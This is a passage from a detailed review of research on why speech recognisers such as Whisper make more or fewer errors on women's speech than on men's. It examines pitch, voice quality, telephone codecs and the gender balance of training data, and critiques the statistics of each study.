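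Dementia raised the error rate considerably, while gender had no significant effect. Quieter speech, greater shimmer and a higher proportion of silence in the recording predicted more errors. Shimmer is variation in strength from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, and can make a voice sound hoarse. Pitch and jitter did not predict errors.

The result is some evidence against pitch as an important cause, but it has the same limit as Goldwater's. Cohn and colleagues measured pitch on an absolute scale, in semitones, but included gender in the same regression. That regression estimates the effect of pitch from differences among women and among men, because the gender term accounts for the average difference between the two groups. The sample is also small. If error rates varied between speakers by 15 points, as in the worked example by Herron and colleagues, a study with groups this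 size could reliably detect only a gender gap of about nine points or more.

*Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) estimates how much several causes contribute to errors on children's speech, including age, gender, pronunciation ability, background noise and the number of words in the recording. Age and the number of words had the largest effects, with fewer errors for older children and longer recordings. Gender had the smallest effect on every model. Girls' and boys' voices differ little before puberty, which is consistent with this result but also means that it reveals little about adults. The age effect can't be used to estimate the effect of pitch, because children learn to speak more clearly as their voices deepen and their vocal tracts lengthen.

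### Whisper and SeamlessM4T in 19 languages

All the studies of adults above used English or French. Attanasio and colleagues looked for explanations across 19 languages. They reasoned that if pitch matters, the gender gap should vary with the difference in pitch between women and men, which is wider in some languages than in others. They tested the large version of Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on sentences read aloud, from Common Voice and Fleurs, and on parliamentary speeches from VoxPopuli, which covers 11 of the languages.

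The researchers express each gap relative to men's error rate. For Japanese and Yoruba, where word boundaries or spelling vary, they count wrong characters instead of wrong words.

Some gaps favoured women and others favoured men, often depending on the collection. The table gives the average gender gap in percentage points, not the relative gap.

| Collection | Languages averaged | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
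|---|---|---|---|
| Fleurs (reading) | 9 | −1.00 | −0.81 |
| Common Voice (reading) | 19 | +1.06 | +1.05 |
| VoxPopuli (parliamentary speeches) | 11 | −0.10 | −0.27 |

The gaps behind these averages varied widely between languages, especially in Common Voice. They were smaller in the parliamentary speeches than in the read sentences. This is some evidence against the idea that informal male speech causes the gender gap, since speakers have more freedom in a speech than when reading a set sentence, although many politicians speak from a prepared text.

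An average error rate can also hide how many people get a usable transcript. Attanasio and colleagues give the example of a user who can tolerate a WER of up to 20%. On the Arabic sentences in Fleurs, Whisper exceeded that limit for 40% of women's recordings and half of men's. On the Dutch sentences, it exceeded the limit equally often for women and men.

Many of the individual gaps are based on very few voices. Fleurs does not identify its speakers, so the researchers used voice-matching software to estimate that it had four women and four men in German, and six women and four men in French. The two collections of read speech could easily disagree because one happened to include an unusually clear speaker.

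The significance test does little to address this. The researchers drew 1,000 random, gender-balanced samples of recordings and ran a t-test on the averages. If the test treats the samples as separate observations, drawing more of them will make almost any gap significant, even though the number of speakers remains at eight or ten.

Common Voice also lets volunteers choose "other" as their gender, a label that may include transgender and non-binary people. In the five languages with enough recordings, error rates for this group ranged from 2% below men's (Spanish, on Whisper) to 53% above (Catalan, on SeamlessM4T). Most were higher than men's, and several of the differences were larger than the usual gap between women and men.

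The samples were tiny, however, from 8 recordings in Catalan to 86 in Spanish. The Catalan recordings total less than a minute of speech, and on Whisper the same speakers had an error rate only 5% above men's. Attanasio and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. The results are a reason to collect more recordings from these speakers, but they don't reliably show how well the models recognise their speech.

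### Pitch, loudness and speaking rate across languages

To look for causes, Attanasio and colleagues measured average pitch, loudness and speaking rate. Pitch differed significantly between women and men in every language and collection, and loudness and speaking rate did in most. The researchers then calculated 18 correlations, covering three measures, three collections and two models, to see whether languages with a larger acoustic difference also had a larger gender gap in error rates.

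Four were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about one:

| Model and collection | Measure | Correlation with the gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T, VoxPopuli | Pitch | −0.83 |
| SeamlessM4T, Fleurs | Speaking rate | +0.62 |
| Whisper, Fleurs | Pitch | −0.53 |
| SeamlessM4T, Common Voice | Speaking rate | −0.51 |

The two results for speaking rate have opposite signs, so they don't support any general rule. The pitch correlation of −0.83 is the only one that stays significant after a standard correction for 18 tests. It also goes against the idea that high pitch raises error rates for women. If the researchers subtracted men's pitch from women's, as they did with error rates, a negative correlation means that SeamlessM4T did relatively better on women in languages where their pitch was further above men's. On the same speeches, Whisper's correlation was only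 −0.30, which was not significant. In Common Voice, the correlations with pitch were weakly positive for both models.

The researchers also used regressions to predict the gap from the acoustic measures. R², the share of the variation that a regression accounts for, averaged 0.24 and never exceeded 0.42. That maximum is hard to reconcile with the correlation of −0.83, which implies that pitch alone accounted for 69% of the variation in one case (0.83 squared is 0.69). The regressions must have used different variables or grouped the data differently.

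Acoustic measures predicted the error rate of individual sentences even less well, with an average R² of 0.03. This doesn't rule out pitch as a cause of the gender gap, or even as the cause of the entire gap, because error rates vary so much from sentence to sentence that even a real gap accounts for little of the variation. For example, if women's and men's error rates differed by 3 points, with equal numbers of sentences from each, and error rates for individual sentences had a standard deviation of 20 points, the speaker's gender would account for only 0.6% of the variation.

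The words speakers used also explained little. Attanasio and colleagues counted parts of speech and names in the transcripts and measured the proportion of content words. Women and men often differed on these measures, even in read speech, where the collectors had chosen the sentences. But the differences did not correlate significantly with the gender gap, and the average R² for predicting error rates was 0.09.

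Wording can affect error rates even within one collection. On the clean half of LibriSpeech, women appeared to have more errors than men, but the gap disappeared once Liu and colleagues controlled for the text. On the harder half, where men had more errors, the same adjustment removed only part of the gap. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but they tentatively attributed it to the sound of the voices.

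### Gender in Whisper's internal representations

Since the recordings offered no clear explanation, Attanasio and colleagues examined the sequence of representations produced by Whisper's encoder. They trained a separate probe, a simple classifier, for each of the first 1,000 positions in the sequence to predict whether the speaker is a woman or a man. They scored each probe with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

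The probes could distinguish women from men fairly easily. They did best at the very first positions and at those after the speech had typically ended. For each of the 19 languages in Common Voice, the researchers averaged the probes' scores over the positions that contained speech and compared the average with Whisper's errors.

The probes' average score had almost no correlation with the error rate for men (0.13) or women (−0.003), but its correlation with the relative gender gap was −0.65. Whisper tended to do relatively better on women in languages where the probes could more easily tell women from men. With only 19 languages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to −0.85, so a relationship probably exists, but its strength is very uncertain.

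A negative correlation means that the gap tends to fall as gender becomes easier to detect, but not necessarily towards zero. In languages where the gap was already negative, a further fall means a greater disadvantage for men. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that developers might reduce disparities by removing gender information from the model. If the correlation were causal, this would raise the gap in every language, which would reduce men's disadvantage where they are worse off but increase women's disadvantage elsewhere.

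The researchers warn that the probes may also have detected something other than gendered voices. In Common Voice, people record themselves on their own equipment, and the Slovak test set has only 13 women. If the same women appeared in both the training and test data, a probe could have learned to recognise individuals or their microphones. In their published description, the researchers mention balancing the samples by gender and speaker, but not keeping the training and test speakers separate.

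### Why comparing languages cannot settle the cause

Languages differ in their amount of training data, recording conditions and volunteers, and any of these could affect both the gender gap and the property proposed to explain it. For example, the English test set in Common Voice has nearly five times as many men as women, while the Hungarian one has more women than men. Nineteen languages, or 11 for the parliamentary speeches, are too few to adjust for many such differences.

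A pattern across languages also need not hold for individual speakers. Suppose that in every language, recognizers make more errors on higher voices, but that the languages with the widest pitch difference between women and men also have the most training recordings of women. Women would then do relatively well in those languages, and the correlation across languages would suggest that high pitch helps recognition, even though it hurts recognition within each language.

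Training data could explain the probing result in a similar way. A model that has heard many women in a language may learn both to recognise their words well and to represent their voices differently from men's, without either causing the other. Attanasio and colleagues wanted to compare the gaps with women's share of the training data in each language, but neither OpenAI nor Meta had released the necessary information.

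## Experiments that alter the voice or the audio channel

Experiments on altered recordings isolate the effect of the voice better than comparisons between speakers or languages do. The speaker and the words stay the same while software changes the pitch, the formants or the sound quality, so any change in the error rate must come from the alteration or from damage done by the software. Few of these experiments use women's voices, and most of the evidence on pitch comes from children, whose voices are higher than women's.

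### One woman at seven pitches

After finding the 14-point gap in YouTube's captions, Tatman ran a small experiment to test whether pitch could explain it. A woman with a standard American accent read the word list from the accent videos into a consumer headset microphone in a quiet room. Her mean pitch was 192 Hz. Tatman used the phonetics program Praat to raise and lower the recording's pitch by 20, 40 and 60 Hz, then uploaded the original and the six altered versions to YouTube. Their mean pitches ranged from 132 Hz, well inside the usual male range, to 252 Hz, near the top of the usual female range.

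The captions had 9 errors in 434 words, and pitch had no significant effect. The WER was therefore about .021, or 2.1%, not the .002 that Tatman gives. This is far below the 51% average for women in the accent videos. Tatman suggests that YouTube's software may have improved since it captioned those videos, or that the clear, careful and slow reading made the task easy.

Such high accuracy makes the test weak. A recogniser outputs the word with the best score, and when speech is very clear, the right word may score much higher than any other. A change in pitch can then worsen the match considerably without changing the output. The same change might cause many errors in a mumbled or accented recording, where the scores are closer. Tatman acknowledges this ceiling effect. Nine errors are also too few to compare seven pitches, and they are not independent, because every version comes from the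 same reading and one oddly pronounced word could account for seven of them.

The experiment is evidence against a large effect of pitch on recognition of this speaker. If WER had risen linearly by 14 points over the 84 Hz between the average Australian man and woman, the six higher-pitched versions would have had about 43 more errors in total than if each had had as many errors as the lowest-pitched version. But one speaker cannot represent women in general, and Tatman called for a larger sample of voices.

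### Children's speech and recognisers trained on adults

Recognition has much more room for improvement on children's recordings. The spoken-digit recogniser that Sinha and Ghai trained on adults had a WER of 0.43% on other recordings of adults and 11.37% on recordings of 101 children aged 6 to 15. It made far more errors on children with higher voices. That alone doesn't show that pitch caused the errors, since the youngest children tend to have the highest voices.

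Sinha and Ghai lowered the pitch of the children's recordings to separate the effects of pitch and age. They first shifted every recording to 130 Hz, the average pitch of the training data. They then used software to make seven versions of each recording, at pitches from 70 to 250 Hz, and kept whichever version, including the original, best fitted the recogniser's acoustic model.

Ghai and Sinha (2016), in *Adaptive feature truncation to address acoustic mismatch*, smoothed the voice's spectrum instead of altering the voice itself. They dropped the higher-numbered MFCCs, which pitch affects most, and got the best overall result on the same children when they kept 4 of the original 13.

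| Children's recordings | All | Below 250 Hz | 250–300 Hz | Above 300 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 11.37% | 6.54% | 17.47% | 39.03% |
| Pitch moved to 130 Hz | 13.20% | 9.49% | 17.96% | 33.71% |
| Pitch moved to the best fit | 9.64% | 6.02% | 14.24% | 30.11% |
| Only 4 MFCCs | 5.21% | 4.20% | 6.33% | 12.64% |

Shifting every child's speech to 130 Hz increased errors overall and helped only the highest voices. The best-fit method reduced errors by 15%, and the benefit was greater for children with higher original pitch, as would be expected if harmonics were causing some of the errors. The recogniser transcribed "five" as "nine" 278 times before the change and 64 times after it, but transcriptions of "eight" as "oh" rose from 281 to 299.

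The MFCCs also changed as the harmonics explanation predicts. In children's recordings of "five", lowering the pitch greatly reduced the spread of C11 and C12, two of the coefficients that describe fine ripples in the spectrum. It hardly changed the spread of C1 and C2, which describe the spectrum's broad shape.

Smoothing more than halved the error rate, but it tests the effect of harmonics less cleanly than lowering the pitch does. Dropping coefficients also blurs the formants, so it matters less that a child's formants are in the wrong place, which may be why smoothing worked so much better. In an earlier experiment that partly separates the two effects, Ghai and Sinha (2009) combined wider filters with fewer coefficients and reduced children's errors by a further 25% after VTLN had already corrected for vocal tract length. An overall shift in formants can't explain that extra gain, but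 formant differences that VTLN's single stretching factor doesn't correct might.

Formant differences caused more recognition errors than pitch differences in *Exploring the Effect of Differences in the Acoustic Correlates* (Ghai and Sinha, 2010), which changed one property of the children's speech at a time and used the same recogniser throughout. Correcting only the formants lowered the WER from 11.37% to 2.95%, while correcting only pitch lowered it to 9.64% and correcting only speaking rate lowered it to 10.31%. Simply adding the pitch correction to the formant correction raised the WER from 2.95% to 3.70%, but a more selective way of combining them lowered it to 2.46%, so pitch may have had a small effect of its own.

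### From children to women

*Transfer Learning for Robust Low-Resource Children's Speech ASR with Transformers* (2022) treats widely spaced harmonics as a problem of children's speech that does not affect adult recordings, because adults' average f0 is lower. But that average includes men, and a woman with an f0 of 220 Hz has harmonics nearly as far apart as those of the average child in the digit experiments, whose f0 is 238 Hz.

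The children below 250 Hz are the closest match to women. Their pitch averaged 222 Hz, and moving it to the best fit lowered their WER only from 6.54% to 6.02%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the gain is uncertain. The best fit was also rarely at a man's pitch. After the change, the children's recordings averaged 191 Hz, slightly below the average for Australian women. But large shifts damage the sound, which could have made lower pitches fit badly.

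Women made up 52 of the 81 speakers in the adult test. If they spoke a proportionate share of the words and made all of the errors, their WER would still be only 0.67%. Children at similar pitches had about ten times that rate, so something other than pitch must have caused most of the children's errors. The recogniser was trained on 107 women and 90 men, and one trained mostly on men might do worse on high voices.

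Smoothing also did little for adults. On read newspaper sentences, dropping one coefficient reduced their WER from 9.92% to 9.76%, and keeping only six raised it to 12.95%. On a similar sentence task, keeping six coefficients worked best for children, cutting their WER from 56.34% to 35.13%. Ghai and Sinha did not separate women from men, so the adult average could hide a benefit for women. They cite work by Garau and Renals in which MFCCs that adapt to the speaker's pitch improved recognition of adults, particularly women.

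Kathania, Shahnawazuddin and colleagues (2019) reported women's results separately in *Role of Linear, Mel and Inverse-Mel Filterbanks in Automatic Recognition of Speech*. They trained their recogniser, a neural network combined with hidden Markov models, on 15.5 hours of British men and women reading news, and tested it on 20 adults, ten of them women. The table gives the published WER for women and a figure for men calculated from the overall rate and the number of words.

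| Change | Women | Men (calculated) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MFCCs) | 6.35% | 5.4% | +1.0 |
| VTLN | 6.11% | 5.5% | +0.6 |
| Pitch scaling | 5.67% | 6.0% | −0.3 |
| Filters of equal width in hertz | 5.94% | 6.3% | −0.3 |
| Pitch-adaptive spectrum | 5.96% | 4.6% | +1.4 |

Pitch scaling helped the women most, but it does not isolate the effect of pitch. The software resampled each recording, which also shifts the formants, and then restored the original speed. It chose the best-fitting shift from a range of an octave up or down, far wider than the range VTLN could use. Pitch scaling's advantage over VTLN therefore may not come from pitch.

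The pitch-adaptive spectrum is a better test of harmonics because it doesn't alter the voice. It adjusts the analysis to the speaker's pitch so that the harmonics leave fewer traces. Recognition improved for both groups but more for men, which suggests that these traces weren't the main reason for the women's higher error rate.

Pitch scaling removed only about 20 errors from the women's 2,864 words, though, and added about 16 to the men's. The researchers give no significance test, and a few difficult speakers could produce changes of that size. Harmonics may affect error rates for women, but these results don't establish that they do.

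The effect of the equal-width filters has two possible explanations. Kathania and colleagues argue that mel filters, which are wide at high frequencies, discard detail there that matters more in women's speech. But with 40 filters, each equal-width filter spans about 390 Hz, while the lowest mel filter spans about 90 Hz. The new filters therefore also blur the low-frequency harmonics that Sinha and Ghai identified as the problem. The change led to about 12 fewer errors on the women's words and about 25 more on the men's. Most of the shift in the gap therefore came from worse recognition of men, and the overall WER rose from 5.87% to 6.11%.

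### Creaky and breathy voice

Fewer experiments have examined voice quality. The most relevant one, from Ghai and Sinha's 2010 work, is again on children, whose voices are breathier than adults'. They altered three measures of how the vocal folds open and close. One was the open quotient, the share of each vibration during which the folds are apart. It averaged 0.86 in the children and 0.78 in the adults. A high open quotient strengthens the lowest harmonics relative to the rest.

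Bringing each measure closer to adult values lowered the WER from 11.37% to between 11.01% and 11.32%, but none of the differences was significant. For most recordings, the unaltered version fitted the recogniser best. Ghai and Sinha attribute this to the adults in the training data, whose voice quality already varied enough to cover the children's.

This is evidence against a large effect of breathiness, at least on spoken digits. But the experiment altered the shape of the vocal-fold pulses, not the hiss of leaking air, which is the part of breathy voice most likely to hide weak harmonics. It also tested only whether making voices less breathy helps, and making adults' voices more breathy could still cause errors if it took them outside the range of the training data.

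The main measured evidence on creaky voice in adults is the regression by Goldwater and colleagues, which found more errors when jitter was extreme. This is a correlation, and people may creak on words that are hard to recognise for other reasons, such as those mumbled at the end of a sentence. Altwlkany and colleagues, whose study of audio compression appears below, also cite work by Lai and Holliday on creaky voice and recognition accuracy in African American English.

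*Lost in Phonation* (2025) altered voice quality under controlled conditions and measured how speech models respond to a speaker. Breathy speech, and speech that turned creaky at the end, often drew warmer or more care-oriented answers, while creaky speech drew more reserved ones. When the models classified emotion, they more often labelled breathy voices calm or neutral. Voice quality evidently affects how these models handle speech, and a model could treat two speakers differently even if it transcribed both perfectly. The study did not measure transcription errors, so it doesn't show whether creak or breathiness raises WER.

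The amount of creak in ordinary speech limits how much it could contribute to a gender gap. In recordings of Finnish, Swedish and American speakers analysed in *Data-driven Detection and Analysis of the Patterns of Creaky Voice* (2020), creak took up between about 4% and 10% of speaking time. If creak doubled the error rate on the words it affects, from 15% to 30%, a speaker who creaks on 10% of words would have a WER only 0.75 points higher than one who creaks on 5%. Creak could raise the error rate substantially for someone who uses it constantly, but differences of this size would not produce the larger gaps in the audits.

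### Telephone and internet audio

Speech often passes through a telephone network or a video call before it reaches a recogniser. Traditional telephone systems sample speech 8,000 times per second, which removes everything above 4,000 Hz. Ghai and Sinha note that this removes some of the higher formants from children's speech. Between 300 and 3,200 Hz, adult speech has three or four formants, while children's speech has only two or three.

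Women should lose less than children. In the tube model, a woman's 14.5 cm vocal tract has its first three formants at about 603, 1,810 and 3,017 Hz, all inside that band. A man's 17.5 cm tract also has three formants there. But other sounds matter besides vowels, and energy above the formants can help too. In the examples of "ee" that Kathania and colleagues plot, the woman's voice has considerable power between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz, all of which a telephone line would remove, while the man's has very little in that range.

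The other part of the channel is the codec, which compresses sound for transmission and reconstructs it at the receiving end. Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025), in *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio*, tested three kinds of codec on the TIMIT recordings of 630 American speakers. G.711 and G.729A are traditional telephone codecs. Opus is common in internet calls, including those on Microsoft Teams and Google Meet. EnCodec is a neural network trained to compress sound. They used a program called ViSQOL to compare each codec's output with the original recordings and estimate how good it would sound to a listener.

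Women's recordings lost more quality than men's with every codec. The researchers express the difference as Cohen's d:

d = (men's mean score − women's mean score) / standard deviation within the groups

The last column of the table expresses d as the chance that a randomly chosen man's recording scores higher than a randomly chosen woman's, assuming both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread. A chance of 50% would mean no difference.

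| Codec | Kilobits per second | d | Chance that the man's scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| G.711 mu-law | 64 | 1.24 | 81% |
| G.711 A-law | 64 | 1.18 | 80% |
| G.729A | 8 | 1.06 | 77% |
| Opus | 6 | 0.80 | 72% |
| Opus | 8 | 0.87 | 73% |
| Opus | 12 | 0.61 | 67% |
| Opus | 24 | 0.23 | 56% |
| EnCodec | 3 | 0.08 | 52% |
| EnCodec | 6 | 0.18 | 55% |
| EnCodec | 12 | 0.32 | 59% |
| EnCodec | 24 | 0.37 | 60% |

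A codec can have a small d and still sound poor. EnCodec had its smallest gender difference at 3 kilobits per second, where its quality was also lowest. A slight difference in quality can also produce a large d if the recordings in each group have similar scores, because d divides the difference by the spread of the scores. A large d therefore does not mean that women's speech became hard to follow.

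The telephone results matter because the old codecs are still heavily used. Infobip, the communications company where the researchers work, handled about 4.3 billion calls with G.711 in the second half of 2024. The researchers suspect that the rules built into telephone codecs suit the spectra of men's voices better. They did not test this, and the explanation doesn't fit G.711 well, because that codec has no model of the voice and rounds each sample to one of a fixed set of levels.

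Lost bandwidth is a simpler possible explanation. If women's speech has more energy above 4,000 Hz, any system that removes those frequencies will remove more of women's speech than men's, and ViSQOL will score the women's recordings lower. This would also fit the much smaller difference for Opus at 24 kilobits per second, a rate high enough to keep higher frequencies. Removing everything above 4,000 Hz from the recordings without using a codec, then scoring them again, would show how much of the difference comes from bandwidth.

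Altwlkany and colleagues measured estimated sound quality, which may not change in step with WER. A recogniser may accurately transcribe muffled sound that listeners dislike, especially if it was trained on telephone speech, which lacks the higher frequencies. Women's WER was about 3 points lower than men's in the telephone conversations that Goldwater and colleagues analysed, and more than 5 points lower in Feng and colleagues' Dutch calls. If the telephone put women at a disadvantage in those tests, other differences between the speakers more than offset it.

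## Experiments that change how much women's speech is in the training data

Fucci and colleagues call the shortage of women in training recordings the key reason that recognisers do worse on women. Researchers can test this directly by training the same recogniser with different proportions of women's speech in the data and checking whether the gender gap changes. In such experiments, the proportion has mattered most when one gender was almost absent.

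### French radio and television

Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019), in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, linked a large gender gap in error rates to a shortage of women in the training data, but they did not vary women's share of it. They trained a classical recogniser with a neural acoustic model on about 100 hours of radio and television, mostly news. Women made up 33% of the 2,506 speakers but only 23% of the speaking time. On 70 hours of test recordings, WER averaged 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men, a gap of 8.6 points.

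The gap depended heavily on the speaker's role and on whether the speech was prepared. Garnerin and colleagues classed people as anchors if they accounted for more than 1% of both the turns and the speaking time in a show, and as occasional speakers if they accounted for less than 1% of both. They also separated prepared speech, such as news reports, from the spontaneous speech in debates and entertainment shows. The table gives medians.

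| Test speech | Women's median WER | Men's median WER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 25% | +4 |
| Anchors | 21% | 21% | 0 |
| Occasional speakers | 39% | 29% | +10 |
| Prepared speech | 18% | 21% | −3 |
| Spontaneous speech | 61% | 37% | +24 |

The differences for anchors and prepared speech were not statistically significant. The other three were.

A shortage of women's recordings does not always make a recogniser less accurate for women than for men. The training data held more than three times as much men's speech as women's, yet the recogniser transcribed women's prepared speech about as well as men's. All the training recordings were prepared speech, so the recogniser had not been trained on spontaneous speech.

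Garnerin and colleagues suggest that speaker adaptation, in which the recogniser uses a person's own recordings to adjust its input features to them, explains the pattern. The adjustment can compensate for an acoustic model that suits men better when there is plenty of material, as there is for anchors but not for occasional speakers. They propose repeating the test without adaptation. If they are right, a gap should then appear among anchors too.

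Differences between programmes could also explain the gap in spontaneous speech. Those recordings make up about 14 of the 70 hours and come from only seven shows. Women had a lower average error rate than men on *La Place du Village* but a higher one on *Le Masque et la Plume*. If women spoke more often in shows with noisy sound or people talking over one another, the recogniser would make more errors on their speech regardless of its training data.

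### LibriSpeech with 30%, 50% and 70% women

Two years later the same researchers, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021), varied women's share of the training data directly in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*. They built three training sets from the LibriSpeech audiobooks, each with 3,816 book readings, with women reading 30%, 50% or 70% of them. They trained an end-to-end recogniser from scratch on each set, and on two smaller sets of 2,671 readings, one by men only and one by women only. They tested the recognisers on the clean half of LibriSpeech's test recordings, which has 87 readings by 40 people who did not appear in the training data.

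| Women's share of training readings | Women's WER | Men's WER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (smaller set) | 14.7% | 9.1% | +5.6 |
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% | +2.6 |
| 50% | 11.0% | 9.1% | +1.9 |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% | +1.3 |
| 100% (smaller set) | 10.9% | 12.7% | −1.8 |

The gap falls at every step and finally reverses, as the training-mismatch explanation predicts. Being left out of the training data also hurt women and men about equally. Women's WER was 3.8 points higher when the training set was all men rather than all women, and men's was 3.6 points higher in the reverse case.

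Men still had the lower error rate when women supplied half or 70% of the readings. The gaps from training only on men and only on women average +1.9 points, the same as the gap with balanced training, so something unrelated to the mix seems to add about two points to the women's rate. The test passages are a more likely cause than women's voices being harder to recognise, because with another recogniser on the same half of LibriSpeech, women's disadvantage disappeared once Liu and colleagues controlled for the text.

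Adding men's speech to the training data also improved recognition of women's speech. The 70% set is the women-only set plus 1,145 readings by men, and these extra readings lowered women's WER from 10.9% to 9.6%.

The choice of individual speakers affected overall accuracy more than the share of women did. Garnerin and colleagues randomly drew two additional balanced training sets, which gave overall WERs of 9.3% and 7.7%, compared with 10.2% for the original balanced set. The results for these three sets differ by up to 2.5 percentage points, while those for the sets with 30%, 50% and 70% women differ by at most 1.2. Retraining on an unchanged set from new random starting values made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that accuracy depends on how closely the training voices happen to resemble the test voices.

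The gender gap varied less than the overall error rate across the three balanced sets, at +1.9, +2.1 and +1.5 points. The gaps at 30% and 70% women fall just outside that range, in the directions that training mismatch predicts, but each of those mixes was tested with only one selection of speakers, so this could be chance. Garnerin and colleagues conclude that the mix has a significant effect only at the extremes.

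They found no sign that a female majority harms men, whose WER was 8.3% whether women made up 30% or 70% of the training data. Patel and colleagues likewise report that, in the wider literature, men's results get worse only when a model is trained solely on women's speech.

### Eleven mixes for fine-tuning Whisper

In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) tried more mixes by fine-tuning the small version of Whisper, which means training the finished model further on a smaller collection. Each of their eleven sets had 2,671 LibriSpeech recordings, and women's share rose from zero to 100% across the sets in steps of ten percentage points. They tested every version on the harder half of LibriSpeech, with 17 women and 16 men. They calculate the gap as men's WER minus women's, so the table reverses its sign.

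| Women's share of fine-tuning data | Women's WER | Men's WER | Overall WER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.69% | 9.07% | 10.26% | +2.62 |
| 0% | 8.48% | 8.42% | 8.45% | +0.06 |
| 10% | 8.15% | 9.62% | 8.88% | −1.47 |
| 20% | 8.02% | 8.48% | 8.24% | −0.46 |
| 30% | 9.20% | 9.99% | 9.59% | −0.79 |
| 40% | 9.11% | 8.33% | 8.72% | +0.78 |
| 50% | 8.50% | 8.94% | 8.72% | −0.44 |
| 60% | 9.07% | 9.16% | 9.12% | −0.09 |
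| 70% | 7.49% | 7.68% | 7.58% | −0.19 |
| 80% | 9.59% | 10.23% | 9.91% | −0.64 |
| 90% | 9.33% | 10.59% | 9.95% | −1.26 |
| 100% | 7.62% | 9.51% | 8.56% | −1.89 |

ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that accuracy and fairness are best at particular mixes of women's and men's speech, and that around 60% to 70% women is the best compromise. The 70% set had the lowest overall WER, 7.58%, but the 80% set had 9.91%, nearly the highest of the eleven. Women's WER rose by 2.1 points between these two sets, and men's rose too. If women's share were responsible for the difference, women's WER should have fallen, or at least held steady, as the share rose.

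The other rows show no clear trend. Across the eleven mixes, women's share has a correlation of 0.07 with women's WER and −0.36 with the gender gap. The second correlation is in the direction that training mismatch predicts, but one of that size could easily arise by chance with only eleven mixes.

The jumps could be due to chance in which speakers were selected, since Garnerin and colleagues saw the overall error rate move by up to 2.5 points when they changed only the speakers. ElGhazaly and colleagues report one model for each mix. Training several models on each mix, with different speakers each time, would show whether the 70% mix did best of the eleven because of its proportions or because of the speakers chosen for it.

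The same 33 people appear in every test, so they cannot have caused the jumps. But they are too few to show how accurately any of these models recognizes women's and men's speech in general. Even the 28% difference Liu and colleagues found between men's and women's error rates on the same test was not statistically significant.

Fine-tuning Whisper without any women's speech cut women's WER from 11.69% to 8.48% and nearly closed the gap with men. OpenAI had already trained Whisper on more than 680,000 hours of audio from the web, which must have included many women, so this result doesn't mean that a recogniser can do without women's speech. Garnerin and colleagues trained a recogniser from scratch on men's speech alone, and it did far worse on women than on men.

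Part of the improvement may have nothing to do with voices. A later paper by ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All*, reports results on the same half of LibriSpeech for Whisper small without fine-tuning. WER was 7.31% for women and 7.91% for men, so the gap (women's WER minus men's) was −0.6 points, compared with +2.6 in the earlier results.

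A difference in scoring is one possible reason. For the later paper, the researchers converted the transcripts and the model's output to a common format, a step that the earlier paper does not mention. Without this step, writing "20" where the transcript has "twenty" counts as an error. Fine-tuning on LibriSpeech would teach Whisper the collection's transcription conventions equally well with men's or women's recordings.

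The earlier paper also attributes errors to the range of pitch in the training data. It explains the 8.88% overall WER when women made up 10% of the training data by a lack of high voices, but that model did better on women (8.15%) than on men (9.62%). The researchers compared plots of the pitch distributions and reported no statistical test of the link between pitch range and errors.

The later paper tested balancing on Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of voice commands, where Whisper's original gap was −8.2 points. Fine-tuning on all the training recordings, 54% of them by women, narrowed the gap to −3.2, while fine-tuning on equal amounts from women and men narrowed it only to −4.4. But the balanced version kept much more of its accuracy on other collections. On LibriSpeech, its WER was 8.0% for women and 8.8% for men, compared with 12.6% and 13.1% for the version fine-tuned on all the recordings.

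ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that the benefits of balancing carry over more consistently to new kinds of speech. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing, because they also trained the balanced version with a learning rate a hundred times lower. Each training step therefore changed Whisper much less, which could by itself explain both results. The change from 54% to 50% women is also too small to have much effect.

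### Women's share of pretraining data

Developers train many recognisers in two stages. The network first learns from recordings without transcripts, for example by predicting hidden or upcoming parts of the sound, and then from a smaller set with transcripts. In *Don't speak too fast*, Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) varied women's share of the data in the first stage only. They pretrained two small networks on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, using seven mixes from all men to all women and at least three random selections of recordings for each mix. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's output to recognise phonemes.

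Pretraining on one gender usually gave the worst results. In one of the networks, phoneme recognition for women got worse quickly as men's share rose, and the reverse happened for men. Adding 10% to 20% of women's speech was enough to close the gap. This agrees with the LibriSpeech experiment by Garnerin and colleagues, where the gap fell by 3 points between 0% and 30% women and by only 1.3 points between 30% and 70%, although the men-only set was also smaller.

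The networks were weak by current standards, getting about half of the phonemes wrong even after pretraining on a standard balanced set. The phoneme classifiers were also trained on LibriSpeech, which is close to balanced, so every version was exposed to women's speech in the second stage.

Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, changed the mix of women and men in the second stage instead. They took six pretrained networks and trained simple phoneme classifiers on speech from women only, men only or equal numbers of both, always with the same total number of speakers. They repeated each experiment five times. The recordings were clean voice commands from American adults.

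Training on equal numbers of women and men nearly always gave the best overall result. A classifier trained on one gender did somewhat better on that gender and worse on the other, mostly when it used the networks' early layers. With equal numbers, accuracy for women and men differed by less than 1%, compared with 4% to 8% between the best and worst dialect groups. If high voices carried too little information, a clear gap between women and men should have remained. However, spoken commands recorded without noise are an easy test, and women's voices could still be at a disadvantage in noise.

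*Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (Herron, Hjuler and colleagues, 2026) compared models pretrained on 960 hours of English audiobooks, on speech in 53 languages, or on French alone. In all of them, children and non-native speakers, rather than women, tended to have the most errors. Further training on transcribed English barely changed the differences between groups. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not control women's share of the pretraining data, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

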